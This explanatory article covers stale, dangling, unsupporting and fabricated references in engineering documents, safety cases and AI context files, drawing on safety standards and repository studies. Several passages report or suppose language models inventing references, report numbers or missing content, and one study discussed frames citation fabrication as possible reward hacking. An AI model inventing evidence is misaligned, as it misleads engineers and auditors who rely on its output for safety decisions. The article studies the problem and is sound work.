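# Dangling and fabricated references in AI-assisted engineering and safety documents

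## What a reference in an engineering document does and how it can fail

Engineers rarely keep everything that justifies a design in one place. A line of code depends on a decision, the decision depends on a test, and whoever signs off the product relies on both. Each of these is an artifact, meaning any document or file that people or tools make during engineering work. A reference in an artifact points to something outside the sentence, such as a file, a function, an earlier decision, a test result, a clause of a standard or a published study. Some references point to things that can't be found, and this was true long before language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more like it. But engineers now draft code and documents with these models, which can write a perfectly formatted reference to something that never existed.

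Take an invented braking controller for a car. When a wheel locks, the software releases brake pressure so that the wheel turns again. Three artifacts bear on how quickly it does so:

- A comment in the code, next to the number 30, reads "Release delay in milliseconds. See DR-14."
- DR-14 is a design record, a short document stating a design decision, its reasons and what it rests on. It sets the delay at 30 milliseconds and gives test report TR-207, on stopping distances on a wet track, as the ground.
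- The safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers security and other properties.) One branch of it contains the claim that the car stops in time on a wet road. The branch ends in an evidence node, the element that points to a test, analysis or other result, and this one points to TR-207.

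An engineer who wants to change the delay can follow the references from the comment to the test, and an auditor can reach the same test from the safety case. Engineers call this traceability, the ability to follow recorded links from a hazard to a requirement, to the design and code, and to the test that checks the requirement, and back again. The measurements are only in TR-207, so if the links to it break, readers can't trace the 30 in the code to the measurements that support it.

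AI tools can enter this chain at any point. A repository stores the project's files and the history of every change to them. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits those files and runs commands to complete a task. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa, 2025) describes tools that take a goal in ordinary language, break it into smaller tasks and carry them out with little human intervention. The agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a written description for reviewers, and the description may also contain references ("delay unchanged, see TR-207"). Because an agent starts each session with no memory of the project, developers leave it a context file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that it reads at the start. In the braking project, that file might contain the line "Design records are in docs/decisions/", which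 is also a reference and one the agent is likely to act on.

### Different failures behind the same missing file

Suppose a reviewer follows the comment to DR-14 and finds no such record. The reference is dangling, which means only that nobody can find its target. This could have happened in several ways, and the reviewer can't tell which from the failed search alone.

Perhaps a colleague merged DR-14 into DR-31 last spring and left the comment alone. The reference is then stale, meaning that its target existed when the programmer wrote it but was later moved or removed. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, give a real case from google/glog, an open-source project. In June 2018 a developer renamed the setting DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE to DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE, but an installation page kept the old name until the researchers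 reported it and the maintainer deleted the page. Documentation goes out of date "silently", as the researchers put it, because no crash or error message follows. Stale references are one symptom of documentation drift, the growing gap between a document's description of a system and the system itself. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, call this drift in context files "context rot" and the resulting stale references "referential rot".

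Other references have no target even when someone first writes them. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked context files against the code they describe and labelled such references "never valid". These included a file name with the wrong capitals (skill.md instead of SKILL.md), folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and files that seem invented. Similar mistakes could happen in the braking project. A programmer might type DR-41 instead of DR-14, or whoever writes DR-14 might cite TR-207 a month before the test date, only for the team to cancel the test. Both mistakes are based on something real, the first on a record with a similar number and the second on a test plan.

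A fabricated reference points to something that never existed, and its writer had no source for it. For example, a language model drafting the next design record adds "See TR-219, cold-weather release test", although nobody has run or considered a cold-weather test. The number fits the project's numbering and the title describes a test that a brake team would run, so a reader can't tell from the page that the reference is fabricated.

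The reviewer needs the history to tell these cases apart. The repository's log will show whether DR-14 ever existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, run a similar check on web links using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They count a dead link as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as hallucinated (the usual word for a language model's plausible falsehoods) if it holds none. They acknowledge that the archive has gaps, so a page that did exist can be counted as hallucinated. Even a complete history can show only that TR-219 never existed, not how the number got onto the page, and an engineer's slip may leave the same trace as a model's invention. Counts of fabricated references therefore usually involve some inference about where a reference came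 from.

The effort is worthwhile because each failure needs a different repair. If DR-14 is stale, the reasoning still exists in DR-31, and someone needs to correct the comment. If the team cancelled the test, it can still run it. There is nothing to recover for TR-219, and whatever the design record based on it never had any support. Rao and colleagues similarly distinguish stale web links, which call for a fresher search index or a check after writing, from invented ones, which call for tying the text more closely to what the model actually retrieved.

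A reference can also be unsupporting, which means that its target exists but does not say or show what the safety case cites it for. For example, the auditor might open TR-207 and find a signed report with the right number on the cover, but the track was dry during the test, or it was wet and the car ran an earlier version of the software with a different delay. This reference passes an existence check, which tests whether the target of a reference can be found. Only a support check, which tests whether the target bears out the claim, would catch the problem. Somebody who knows what the claim requires has to read the report to do that check. A script can run an existence check on a whole safety case in seconds, but reading every cited report takes far longer, so unsupporting references are the most awkward of these failures for an auditor.

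The two checks are also harder to separate than they look. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes published references that pair an invented title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. In a braking project, the equivalent would be citing "TR-219, cold-weather release test" when TR-219 is a report on pedal wear. A script will catch this only if it compares the title as well as the number. A reference can also be partly wrong and still lead the reader to the right document. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes entries with one wrong field, such as a page number, from entries whose author, title and venue are all wrong, so that the reader ends up at a different work. User manuals need a similar distinction. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI-written documentation,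 separates invented commands from false descriptions of real ones.

Any measured rate depends on these definitions and on what counts as a reference. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) rechecked its unresolved references and found that some were bare file extensions such as ".ts", while others pointed into build folders that projects do not normally store in the repository. Excluding these changed the result, and so did ignoring bare file names. Ghimire and Damian had to remove placeholders and example paths by hand. Treude and Baltes count a name only if it was in the code when the context file first appeared, and they discard as noise any name absent both then and now. This rule is sensible for finding stale references, but it never counts fabricated ones.

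### Why a language model writes a pointer to nothing

A language model continues patterns, and references have strong ones. In a design record full of TR-numbers, the words "confirmed by" make another TR-number likely, whether or not a report stands behind it. The pattern does not reveal which numbers are real. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse arbitrary facts of this kind, with birthdays as their example. They asked a model for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. To see why, they imagine using the model for a yes-or-no test on a mixture of half valid statements and half random plausible errors, and prove that

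error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the yes-or-no test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, or for the titles of test reports in a company's private archive, there are far more wrong answers than right ones, so |V|/|E| is small. A well-calibrated model that cannot tell real answers from made-up ones will then generate made-up ones. The bound applies to a model after its initial training on text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors.

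Later training could teach a model to reply that way more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of models discourage it by awarding a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes more of the problem to next-word prediction, which favours fluency over accuracy, whereas Kalai and colleagues hold that their result does not depend on that task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, but a signal for a "known entity" can override the refusal, sometimes wrongly. A familiar-looking report number might have a similar effect, though the study did not test this. *Where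 Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) identifies a small set of neurons linked to errors in particular fields of a citation, and amplifying them produced more errors.

Templates make the problem worse because a line such as "Verified by: ____" calls for an entry whether or not a test exists. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models the same unanswerable question and changed only the answer format. One input was a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. In prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acknowledged that it had no information about the customer's mood. When a form required it to choose from a fixed list, it invented a mood. In a free-text field of the same form, it wrote that no quote was available, so the invention appeared where the format left no room for a disclaimer. Some other models refused to fill in the form at all. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option helped some models,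 but others ignored it. Usman's forms did not ask for document numbers, but an evidence field that accepts only an identifier also leaves no room for a disclaimer.

A plain request for sources can have a similar effect. In the control condition of Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the models produced no formal citations unless prompted to. Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) varied only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in models that had been further trained to act as assistants, but not generally in models without that training. Asking for an equally long answer did not produce the full rise. Naboulsi leaves the cause open: training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced, or the models may simply be following the instruction to cite. Following the requested format can also hide fabrication. When Zhao, Tang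 and Qian required references from a particular span of years in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), the models almost always kept to the dates and format, but fewer of the references proved to be real.

Sometimes the file the model needed was never in its input. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied models, now old, that did not have access to the whole project they were writing for. One task needed a function called generate_default_observer_schema_dict, but a model called generate_default_schema, a reasonable guess that did not exist in the project. A current coding agent can search the repository, so it has less need to guess. But TR-207 may be in a test laboratory's own document system, which the agent cannot access, and a search tool helps only if the model relies on what it finds. Rao and Callison-Burch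 found that models with web search were still much more accurate about famous papers than about recent ones, which suggests they were relying on memory. Anthropic tests for missing files with prompts that mention an attachment but do not include it. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the model still invented some of the missing content.

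### What needs measuring

In practice, it matters how often references fail in these ways when AI helps to write engineering and safety documents. Engineers working without AI also mistype numbers, cite tests that never take place and forget to update comments, so any count of failures needs a human baseline from the same kind of document, with the same definition of a reference. The effect on checking matters just as much. An auditor reviewing the braking controller's safety case may not notice that TR-219 does not exist, or may lose a day looking for it and have no time left to discover that the track in TR-207 was dry.

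## What safety standards and safety cases require of a reference

How much a missing test report matters depends on what the engineers have rested on it. Safety engineers often draw that structure as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body for safety engineers). As an outline, the safety case for the braking controller might begin like this:

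- Goal G1: "The braking controller is acceptably safe on public roads."
  - Context C1: "Controller software, version 5.2."
  - Strategy S1: "Argument over each hazard in the hazard log."
    - Context C2: "Hazard log, issue 3."
    - Goal G2: "The car stops in time on a wet road."
      - Goal G3: "With a 30-millisecond release delay, wet-track stopping distances stayed within the limit."
        - Solution Sn1: "TR-207, section 4."
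    - Goal G4: "The driver can steer during hard braking."
      - Solution Sn2: "TR-198, section 2."
    - Goal G5: "The brakes work correctly below freezing." (undeveloped)

A goal is a claim, a single statement that is either true or false. The strategy explains how the goals below it together support the goal above it, here by taking the hazards one at a time. A context fixes the scope of everything beneath it, so a test of software version 5.1 would not fit under C1. A solution, GSN's evidence node, is only a reference to an item of evidence. It makes no claim, so its text is a noun phrase rather than a sentence. SCSC recommends that a solution point to the exact section of a report and that the goal directly above it state what the report shows, as G3 does.

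The hollow diamond beneath G5 in the diagram marks an undeveloped element, meaning that the argument for cold weather does not exist yet. A language model asked to finish the draft could replace the diamond with "TR-219, cold-weather release test". A reviewer would then see a finished branch instead of an open task.

### What goes when one report goes

The arrows in a GSN diagram run from each claim down to whatever supports it. They must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. This makes the diagram a directed acyclic graph. One element can have several parents, so the diagram need not be a tree. TR-207, for example, might also support a claim elsewhere in the case.

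Suppose the team has run a real cold-weather test and completed G5, so that every branch ends in a report, and then nobody can find TR-207. Sn1 now refers to a missing report, so G3 has no support, and neither does G2, which relied on G3 alone. S1 is the argument that the controller is safe because the engineers have dealt with every hazard in the log. One of those hazards is now open, so G1 no longer follows, even though the branches on steering and cold weather are intact. G1 may still be true, and the car may stop well in the rain, but the safety case no longer justifies G1.

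Citing a second report would not necessarily have helped. If G3 cited both TR-207 and TR-211, the diagram would mean that the two together establish the claim, and a reader couldn't tell whether TR-211 was enough alone. SCSC suggests giving each report its own goal, so that readers can see what it contributes.

Under the same guidance, an author who can't find the evidence should weaken the claim directly above the gap until the remaining evidence supports it, then work back up through every claim that depends on it. If the only surviving report covers a dry track, G3 must be limited to dry roads, and so must G2. G1 then becomes a claim that the controller is safe when it isn't raining. SCSC gives "The system is safe on Tuesdays" as a similar example of an argument too narrow to be useful.

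References in context elements are easier to overlook. If the hazard log in C2 disappears, every report in the case still opens, but nobody can tell whether the branches cover every hazard.

### The links that standards and laws demand

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. The references in a safety case may therefore have to work for decades.

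ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, requires a safety case. According to *Managing an ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2016), the edition then in force gave no practical guidance on how to develop one or how an assessor should evaluate its argument. The standard is more exact about traceability. According to a summary by the software supplier Claytex, Part 8 calls for safety requirements that engineers can trace both to their source and to the requirements derived from them. SodiusWillert's *6 Steps To Maintain ISO 26262 Traceability Across Automotive Suppliers* describes the two directions as forward to the implementation and backward to the origin. Engineers can follow links forward from the hazards to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backward from the code to find functions that no requirement called for. Verification Academy's *Intelligent Requirements Traceability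 for ISO 26262* quotes a clause of the standard that recommends suitable software for managing requirements.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, names the pairs of artifacts that need links, from system requirements down to source code and from requirements to test results. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends forward and backward traceability for less critical software and "highly recommends" it for more critical software. UL 4600, the standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, is organized around the safety case.

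| Rule | Links | Direction | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Safety requirement to its source, to derived requirements or design, and to its verification | Both | Reviewers and assessors, more independent of the project as the risk rises |
| DO-178C (2011) | System requirement, high-level and low-level software requirements, source code; also requirement, test case, test procedure, result | Both | The developer's reviewers, some independent of the author, then the certification authority |
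| IEC 61508 (2010) | Safety need, system requirement, software requirement, design, tests | Both | An assessor from outside the project, the department or the company, depending on the risk |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Claim, argument, evidence | Claim to evidence | The developer, then an independent assessor |
| EU AI Act | Technical file to design description and signed test reports | None specified | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems; authorities on request |
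| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity risks and legal requirements to design measures and test reports | None specified | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body for some riskier products; authorities on request |

The two EU laws prescribe what a file must contain but let the manufacturer decide how its parts refer to each other. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must write the technical documentation before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. The file includes test logs and test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, so the deadline for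 a given product depends on that amendment.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from routers to industrial sensors. Its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, and its documentation duties begin on 11 December 2027. The documentation must contain a cybersecurity risk assessment, an explanation of how the Act's essential requirements apply to the product, and reports of tests against those requirements. The braking controller would fall outside most of both laws, because cars have their own approval rules.

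Self-assessment leaves much of this checking to the company that wrote the file. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a small company preparing to show that its wildfire monitor, PATROLIoT, complies with the Cyber Resilience Act. The product is not in the Act's "important" or "critical" categories, so the company assesses its own compliance. The relevant facts are scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records, and a company without compliance staff is often unsure which of them count as evidence.

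### A complete set of links can still be false

Under most of these rules, every requirement must link to some target. The graph of these links is complete when no requirement lacks one. For the graph to be accurate as well, each target must exist and must show what the requirement needs. A complete graph can still fail either of these conditions, which are the existence and support checks described earlier.

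In an invented project, each of 100 requirements has a link to a test report. Four links lead to reports that don't exist, and six lead to real reports about something else. The project's dashboard shows that 100% of the requirements have links. A script that tried to open every report would find that 96% of the links work, and an engineer who read the reports would find that 90% of the links lead to relevant ones. If one requirement's field had been empty and a language model had filled it with the fabricated reference TR-219, the dashboard figure would have risen from 99% to 100% with no gain in support. A manager who watched only that figure would have mistaken the change for progress.

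Ikhwantri and colleagues' AI system searched the company's documents and wrote 70 assurance cases for the wildfire monitor. Of the 356 evidence nodes, 307 (86.2%) contained a reference to an artifact. They present this as a measure of traceability, not of whether the evidence is correct. They also treat the 49 nodes without a reference as useful, because these show where the company's documentation may have gaps. A system required to reach 100% would hide those gaps. The 307 references came from only 42 distinct source entries, of which just 22 had a file extension, so a script might have trouble locating some of the rest.

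The consultancy LHP describes the human version of the problem in *What auditors look for in an ISO 26262 safety case*. It lists the failures that it says dominate audit findings. One is evidence that supports a claim close to the one in the safety case, but not the claim itself, as with the dry-track report under a wet-road goal. Another is a mass of evidence that hides an unresolved claim. LHP gives no counts to show how often each occurs. Safety engineers call the extreme case "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the argument.

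In its review guidance for GSN, SCSC tells reviewers to check that the evidence exists and that it supports the claims as written. One of its examples of weak support is using tests of an old version of a program to support a claim about a new one. But this advice is in the informative part of the document. The binding part governs how to draw the diagram, so a diagram can follow every binding rule and still cite TR-219.

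One partial remedy is to require a reason for each link. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* lists, in each table row, a requirement from the standard, the steps in the company's process that meet it, and an argument, based only on those steps, for why they are enough. A reviewer can challenge an argument more easily than a bare document number. But the tables show only that the work will comply if the team follows the process faithfully, not whether the team did so on a particular project.

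### Whether a document can be evidence at all

Mallory Graydon, a safety researcher at NASA, would object to calling a test report evidence. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) states the objection as a slogan, "Evidence is Not an Artifact". Graydon and six co-authors make the full argument in another paper.

*Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023) begins with a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. The rock is not evidence by itself. It may be evidence that a rock broke the window, or that a rock scratched the floor, depending on what somebody wants to know. Evidence is always evidence *of* some claim, and it serves as a premise in an argument for that claim. Both the premise and the claim must be statements that can be true or false. A photograph therefore cannot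 be a premise, but the statement that someone took it can.

The premise rarely suffices alone. To find what else the argument needs, McCardel and colleagues imagine a well-informed opponent who accepts X and still denies Y, and ask what the opponent might believe. Perhaps the rock was already there before the window broke. Whatever the author believes to the contrary goes into the argument as a further premise, and the conclusion gets a qualifier such as "likely", since more facts could always upset it. For the braking controller the result might be:

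- X: In the test that TR-207 records, the car stopped within the limit on every run.
- B1: The track was as wet as the requirement specifies.
- B2: The car ran the same software as the cars on sale.
- B3: The measuring equipment was accurate.
- Therefore, very likely, Y: The car stops in time on a wet road.

Writing out the premises this way distinguishes failures that look alike in a list of documents. If the track was dry, X is true and B1 is false. If the car ran older software, B2 is false. If somebody deleted TR-207 by accident, all four premises may still be true, and the engineers who ran the test may have the raw data. With TR-219, the equivalent of X is false.

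The argument also applies to compliance with a standard. One of the paper's examples is the step from "the software met the objectives of DO-178C" to "the software satisfies its requirements." McCardel and colleagues point out that this step could fail because, among other reasons, no assessor has time to revisit every part of every artifact. They also advise readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence. That advice counts against treating the percentage of completed links as a measure of safety.

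GSN is partly consistent with their view. A solution is a reference to an artifact, and SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), which describes the notation for software tools, mentions a node type called ArtifactReference in the related data format SACM. But SCSC recommends placing a goal directly above a solution, and that goal states what the evidence shows, much like X. The background beliefs are more likely to be left out. An author could record B1 to B3 using GSN's symbols for assumptions and context, but the notation doesn't force anyone to think of them.

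Checking links is still useful in practice. An auditor who was not at the test track can learn what happened there only from records, and cannot confirm it if the record is missing. A script that checks links can show with little effort that part of an argument is broken, though it can never show that the argument is sound. SCSC likewise expects software to handle some structural checks, such as finding claims that have no support.

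Links also have uses besides proof. If an engineer shortens the release delay to 25 milliseconds, they can follow the links to find that TR-207 is a test to repeat. They could not do this with a well-argued paragraph that had no links. *Traceability concept*, from the open-source car software project Eclipse S-CORE, gives this kind of impact analysis as a reason for links, along with measuring test coverage and tracking implementation. The project requires links for each individual requirement, at least in safety-relevant work. Links between whole documents would be of little help when a single number changes.

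Checks of this kind also catch ordinary mistakes. *Tool Requirements*, a preview page for a tool that manages such documentation, includes a rule that every identifier must be unique. The rule is rated ASIL B, the second-lowest of ISO 26262's four risk levels. The next rule, on how to name identifiers, has the note "cannot check non-existent 'doc__naming_conventions'" beside it. These rules for references therefore contain a dangling reference, but the note makes it visible, so somebody can fix it.

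### What the rules say about text drafted by AI

ISO 26262, DO-178C and IEC 61508 all predate the use of language models in engineering, and none has a clause on text that a model drafted. Their closest rules cover software tools and depend mainly on whether a tool's mistake could affect safety and whether a later step would catch it.

Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool, meaning show that it is dependable enough for its job, if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. ISO 26262 has a similar test, in which the team judges whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to reveal one, and how likely the team is to notice. If it is confident of noticing, the tool needs no qualification. So a language model could draft the braking project's trace tables without qualification, provided that engineers check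 each entry. If the model also did the checking and nobody verified its checks, the team would have to qualify it, which would be hard because the model can give different answers to the same question.

The exemption therefore depends on the human check, and the rules were written for other tools. SCSC notes that DO-178C separates tools whose output becomes part of the delivered product from tools with an ancillary role. IEC 61508 puts text editors in its least demanding class because their output cannot enter the running program. An engineer might reasonably put a language model that drafts reports in the same class, although the model, unlike a text editor, can add content the engineer didn't write, such as a cold-weather test in a design record.

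Regulators have written far more about AI inside products than about AI used to write the paperwork. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* sets expectations for AI in the agency's software and decision-making. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion to the car standards, covers AI in vehicles. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI in applications for new drugs, but excludes the use of AI to write the application, so long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of the results. The EU AI Act's disclosure requirement for AI-generated text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it doesn't cover a private technical file.

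The US Federal Aviation Administration has been more welcoming. In its roadmap for AI safety, quoted by Graydon and Lehman, it says that certification documents "can also be auto generated through similar applications". Graydon and Lehman surveyed the proposals for doing so and found no demonstration that it works. They want several questions answered first, including one about the quality of evidence citations. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, replied to their survey that models can usefully draft safety documents if engineers confine them to sources that someone can verify. That condition would exclude TR-219 but allow the dry-track TR-207.

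Without special rules, the general rules apply to a document whether a person or an AI drafted it. The manufacturer must still produce the test report behind each claim, and the AI Act requires a responsible person to have signed that report.

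## What studies of real code repositories find

Researchers can measure broken references most easily in open-source projects, because the code, the documentation and the history of both are public. Most of these projects are on GitHub, a website that hosts code repositories. A repository records each set of changes a developer saves as a commit, with a date, an author and a short message. Researchers can therefore check whether a reference's target exists in the project today and whether it existed when the document was written. Several groups did this with human-written documentation before coding agents were common, and their results provide a baseline for comparison.

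### Documentation that people wrote

In their 2022 study, Tan and colleagues checked the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and all 2,279 of Google's. They drew up the list in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so people must have written nearly all of the text. Their program, DOCER (for "Detecting Outdated Code Element References"), works in four steps:

1. It extracts everything that looks like a name from the code, such as HttpClient, from the project's README (its introductory page) and wiki. To find the names it uses regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a piece of text.
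2. It counts how often each name occurs in the source code as of the day when somebody last edited the document. Only exact matches count.
3. It counts again in the current code.
4. If the old count is above zero and the current one is zero, it flags the name as outdated.

File names need an exception because code rarely contains its own location. DOCER counts a file name as a match if a file exists at the given path.

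In an example from *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023), a README lists the functions add, subtract, multiply and divide, and a developer submits a pull request that deletes subtract and divide and adds power. The counts for the two deleted functions fall to zero while the README still lists them, so a version of DOCER that runs on every pull request posts a warning. DOCER checks only for names that have vanished, so it does not warn that the README omits power, and it would also miss a listed function that never existed.

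These are the results for the projects as they stood in 2022, leaving out those whose documentation contained no name that matched the code:

| Projects | Outdated references | Documents with at least one | Projects with at least one | Average time outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most popular | 3.9% of 201,852 | 19.2% of 9,784 | 28.9% of 918 | 4.7 years |
| Google's | 2.7% of 48,078 | 9.7% of 2,947 | 5.4% of 1,879 | 4.2 years |

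Tan and colleagues suggest that Google's projects did better because most of them are small. They also checked the full history of 800 popular projects and found that 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some point. That figure probably includes some cases that nobody would call outdated documentation. When developers delete a large batch of files and later restore them, DOCER records many references as outdated and then as repaired, even though nobody has edited the documentation.

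These figures count flagged references, and some of the flags are wrong. The researchers notified 15 Google projects of 19 flagged references. Four projects responded positively, four called the reports false alarms, and seven had not replied by publication. In one false alarm, a build setting no longer appeared in the code, but people with several versions of Python installed still needed it.

A project usually has no control over the web pages it links to. In *9.6 Million Links in Source Code Comments*, Hata, Treude and colleagues (2019) collected links from 25,925 repositories and tried all 382,650 distinct addresses. Of these, 9.1% returned "404 not found". Some of the dead addresses had never worked, because a developer had mistyped them or made them up to illustrate a format. Developers had revised fewer than 9% of the links in a sample, but they didn't seem indifferent to the problem,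 since all nine projects that responded to the researchers' proposed repairs accepted them.

Links in commit messages appear to fail far more often. Xiao, Baltes and colleagues (2023), in *18 Million Links in Commit Messages*, could not open 70% of 6.7 million distinct links. But most of the sites with many failures hosted repositories for Subversion, an older system for recording changes. Software that moved projects from Subversion to Git, the system GitHub uses, automatically added the old addresses to the commit messages. Xiao and colleagues note that losing such an address does not necessarily mean losing important information. They also counted redirected links as failures, whereas Hata's 9.1% covers only one kind of error. Comparing the two percentages therefore gives little evidence about whether developers take more care over comments than over commit messages.

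In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found 83,241 apparent mentions of functions in the comments of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Of these, 8,258 (9.9%) matched no existing function. The researchers then traced the names through the kernel's history, using a language model to work out which function each comment meant, and were left with only 869 stale references. Some of the other names had no match even when the developer wrote the comment. Others, such as "decrypt()" in a remark about decryption in general, did not refer to a particular function.

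One of the stale references was in a comment from January 2010 that named the function hw_perf_group_sched_in(). Another change removed the function that April, but the comment stayed for some fifteen years, next to a condition that could no longer occur. Sun and colleagues submitted a patch to remove both. Of the 75 patches they sent to the kernel's maintainers, 50 had been successful by the time they published.

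Some human-written documents have few references to check. *Establishing Traceability Links between Release Notes & Software Artifacts* (2025) looked at release notes, which tell users what changed in a new version. It found that 47% of release artifacts in several popular projects had no links to the underlying changes, and another 12% had broken or incorrect ones.

### Context files and the arithmetic of stale references

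Treude and Baltes ran DOCER, with its patterns unchanged, on 612 context files from 356 randomly chosen repositories. They used the day each context file first appeared as the earlier of the two dates. They found at least one stale reference in 82 repositories (23.0%), but only 230 of the 18,048 references that had matched the code on the earlier date were stale (1.27%).

The two percentages differ so much because one bad reference is enough to put a whole repository in the count. The average repository had about 51 references. If each of these had an independent 1.27% chance of being stale, the share of repositories with at least one stale reference would be

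1 − (1 − 0.0127)^51 ≈ 48%

The actual share is about half that, partly because stale references cluster. One repository had 20 of them, although the median among affected repositories was one. Repositories also differ in how many references they contain, and those with only a few are less likely to contain a stale one. Clustering was stronger in the popular projects of 2022, where 7,910 outdated references came from 265 projects, an average of about 30 each. The percentage of references that are stale is useful to someone about to follow a single reference, while someone deciding whether to trust a whole file needs to know how many files contain an error.

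Both percentages also include false alarms. One of the researchers inspected 50 flags and judged 32 (64%) genuine, 12 false and 6 unclear. The genuine ones included references to a model-conversion script that was no longer in the mistral.rs project and to a function, runDAGs, that the developers of dagu had apparently renamed. If 64% of all 230 flags are genuine, that leaves about 147, or 0.8% of references. The 23.0% can't be corrected this way, because a repository with several flags stays in the count even if only one is genuine.

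DOCER also undercounts outdated references. It looked up each name in the code from the day the context file first appeared, so it missed any reference to code that developers added later and then removed. Treude and Baltes treat their 23.0% as a sign that the check works on context files rather than a precise estimate of how common the problem is. Context files are a recent invention, whereas many of the READMEs and wikis had years to go out of date, so the lower rate for context files (1.27%, compared with 3.9%) does not show that developers maintain them better.

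### Path claims, rules and who wrote them

Ghimire and Damian made a fairer comparison between context files and READMEs from the same set of projects. They collected 41,090 path claims, which are statements that a particular file or folder exists, from 3,602 context files in 3,346 projects. Their program could not find 2,182 of these paths, or 5.3%. It could not find 226 of the 1,857 paths claimed in READMEs, or 12.2%.

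Many of these paths were missing for good reasons. A README often describes files that users will create in their own projects, and a context file may mention a folder that exists only after somebody builds the software. So the researchers took a random sample of 300 missing paths and judged which were real errors. In context files 76 of 180 were (42%), and in READMEs 35 of 120 (29%). Applying those proportions to all the missing paths gives:

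- Context files: 2,182 × 76/180 ≈ 921 real errors, and 921/41,090 ≈ 2.2%
- READMEs: 226 × 35/120 ≈ 66 real errors, and 66/1,857 ≈ 3.5%

This correction removes most of the apparent gap between context files and READMEs. Sampling uncertainty gives 95% intervals of 1.9% to 2.6% for context files and 2.7% to 4.6% for READMEs. In the 453 projects where both documents contained path claims, the estimates were 2.1% for context files and 3.3% for READMEs, which Ghimire and Damian regard as similar. They also checked 100 of the paths that the program had found, and 99 were correct. These checks only test whether a path exists. If a context file said that a folder held the database code when it held something else, the program would still count the path as found.

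Project histories show that, of the 2,182 missing paths, 1,737 had not existed at any time while the claim was in the file, and 445 had existed but later disappeared. In the sample, 30 of the 32 paths that had disappeared were real errors, compared with 31% of the others. Applying these rates to all the missing paths gives about 540 claims that were wrong from the start (56%) and 417 that became outdated (44%).

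If all 540 were fabricated, fabricated paths would make up about 1.3% of path claims in context files. The true share must be lower, because the 540 include the wrong capitals and unbuilt folders described earlier. In 27 of the 76 real errors the researchers labelled, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository, which suggests that someone had moved or renamed it.

Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 claims that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. During that time 1,151 (2.6%) went stale, typically within three weeks of being written. Developers or their agents corrected or removed 706 of these (61%), mostly in the same commit that moved the code. Claims that weren't fixed straight away tended not to be fixed at all. The 445 stale claims that remained had been wrong for a median of 59 days. That is much less than the average of 4.7 years in the popular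 projects of 2022, but a context file only a few months old can't have been wrong for years.

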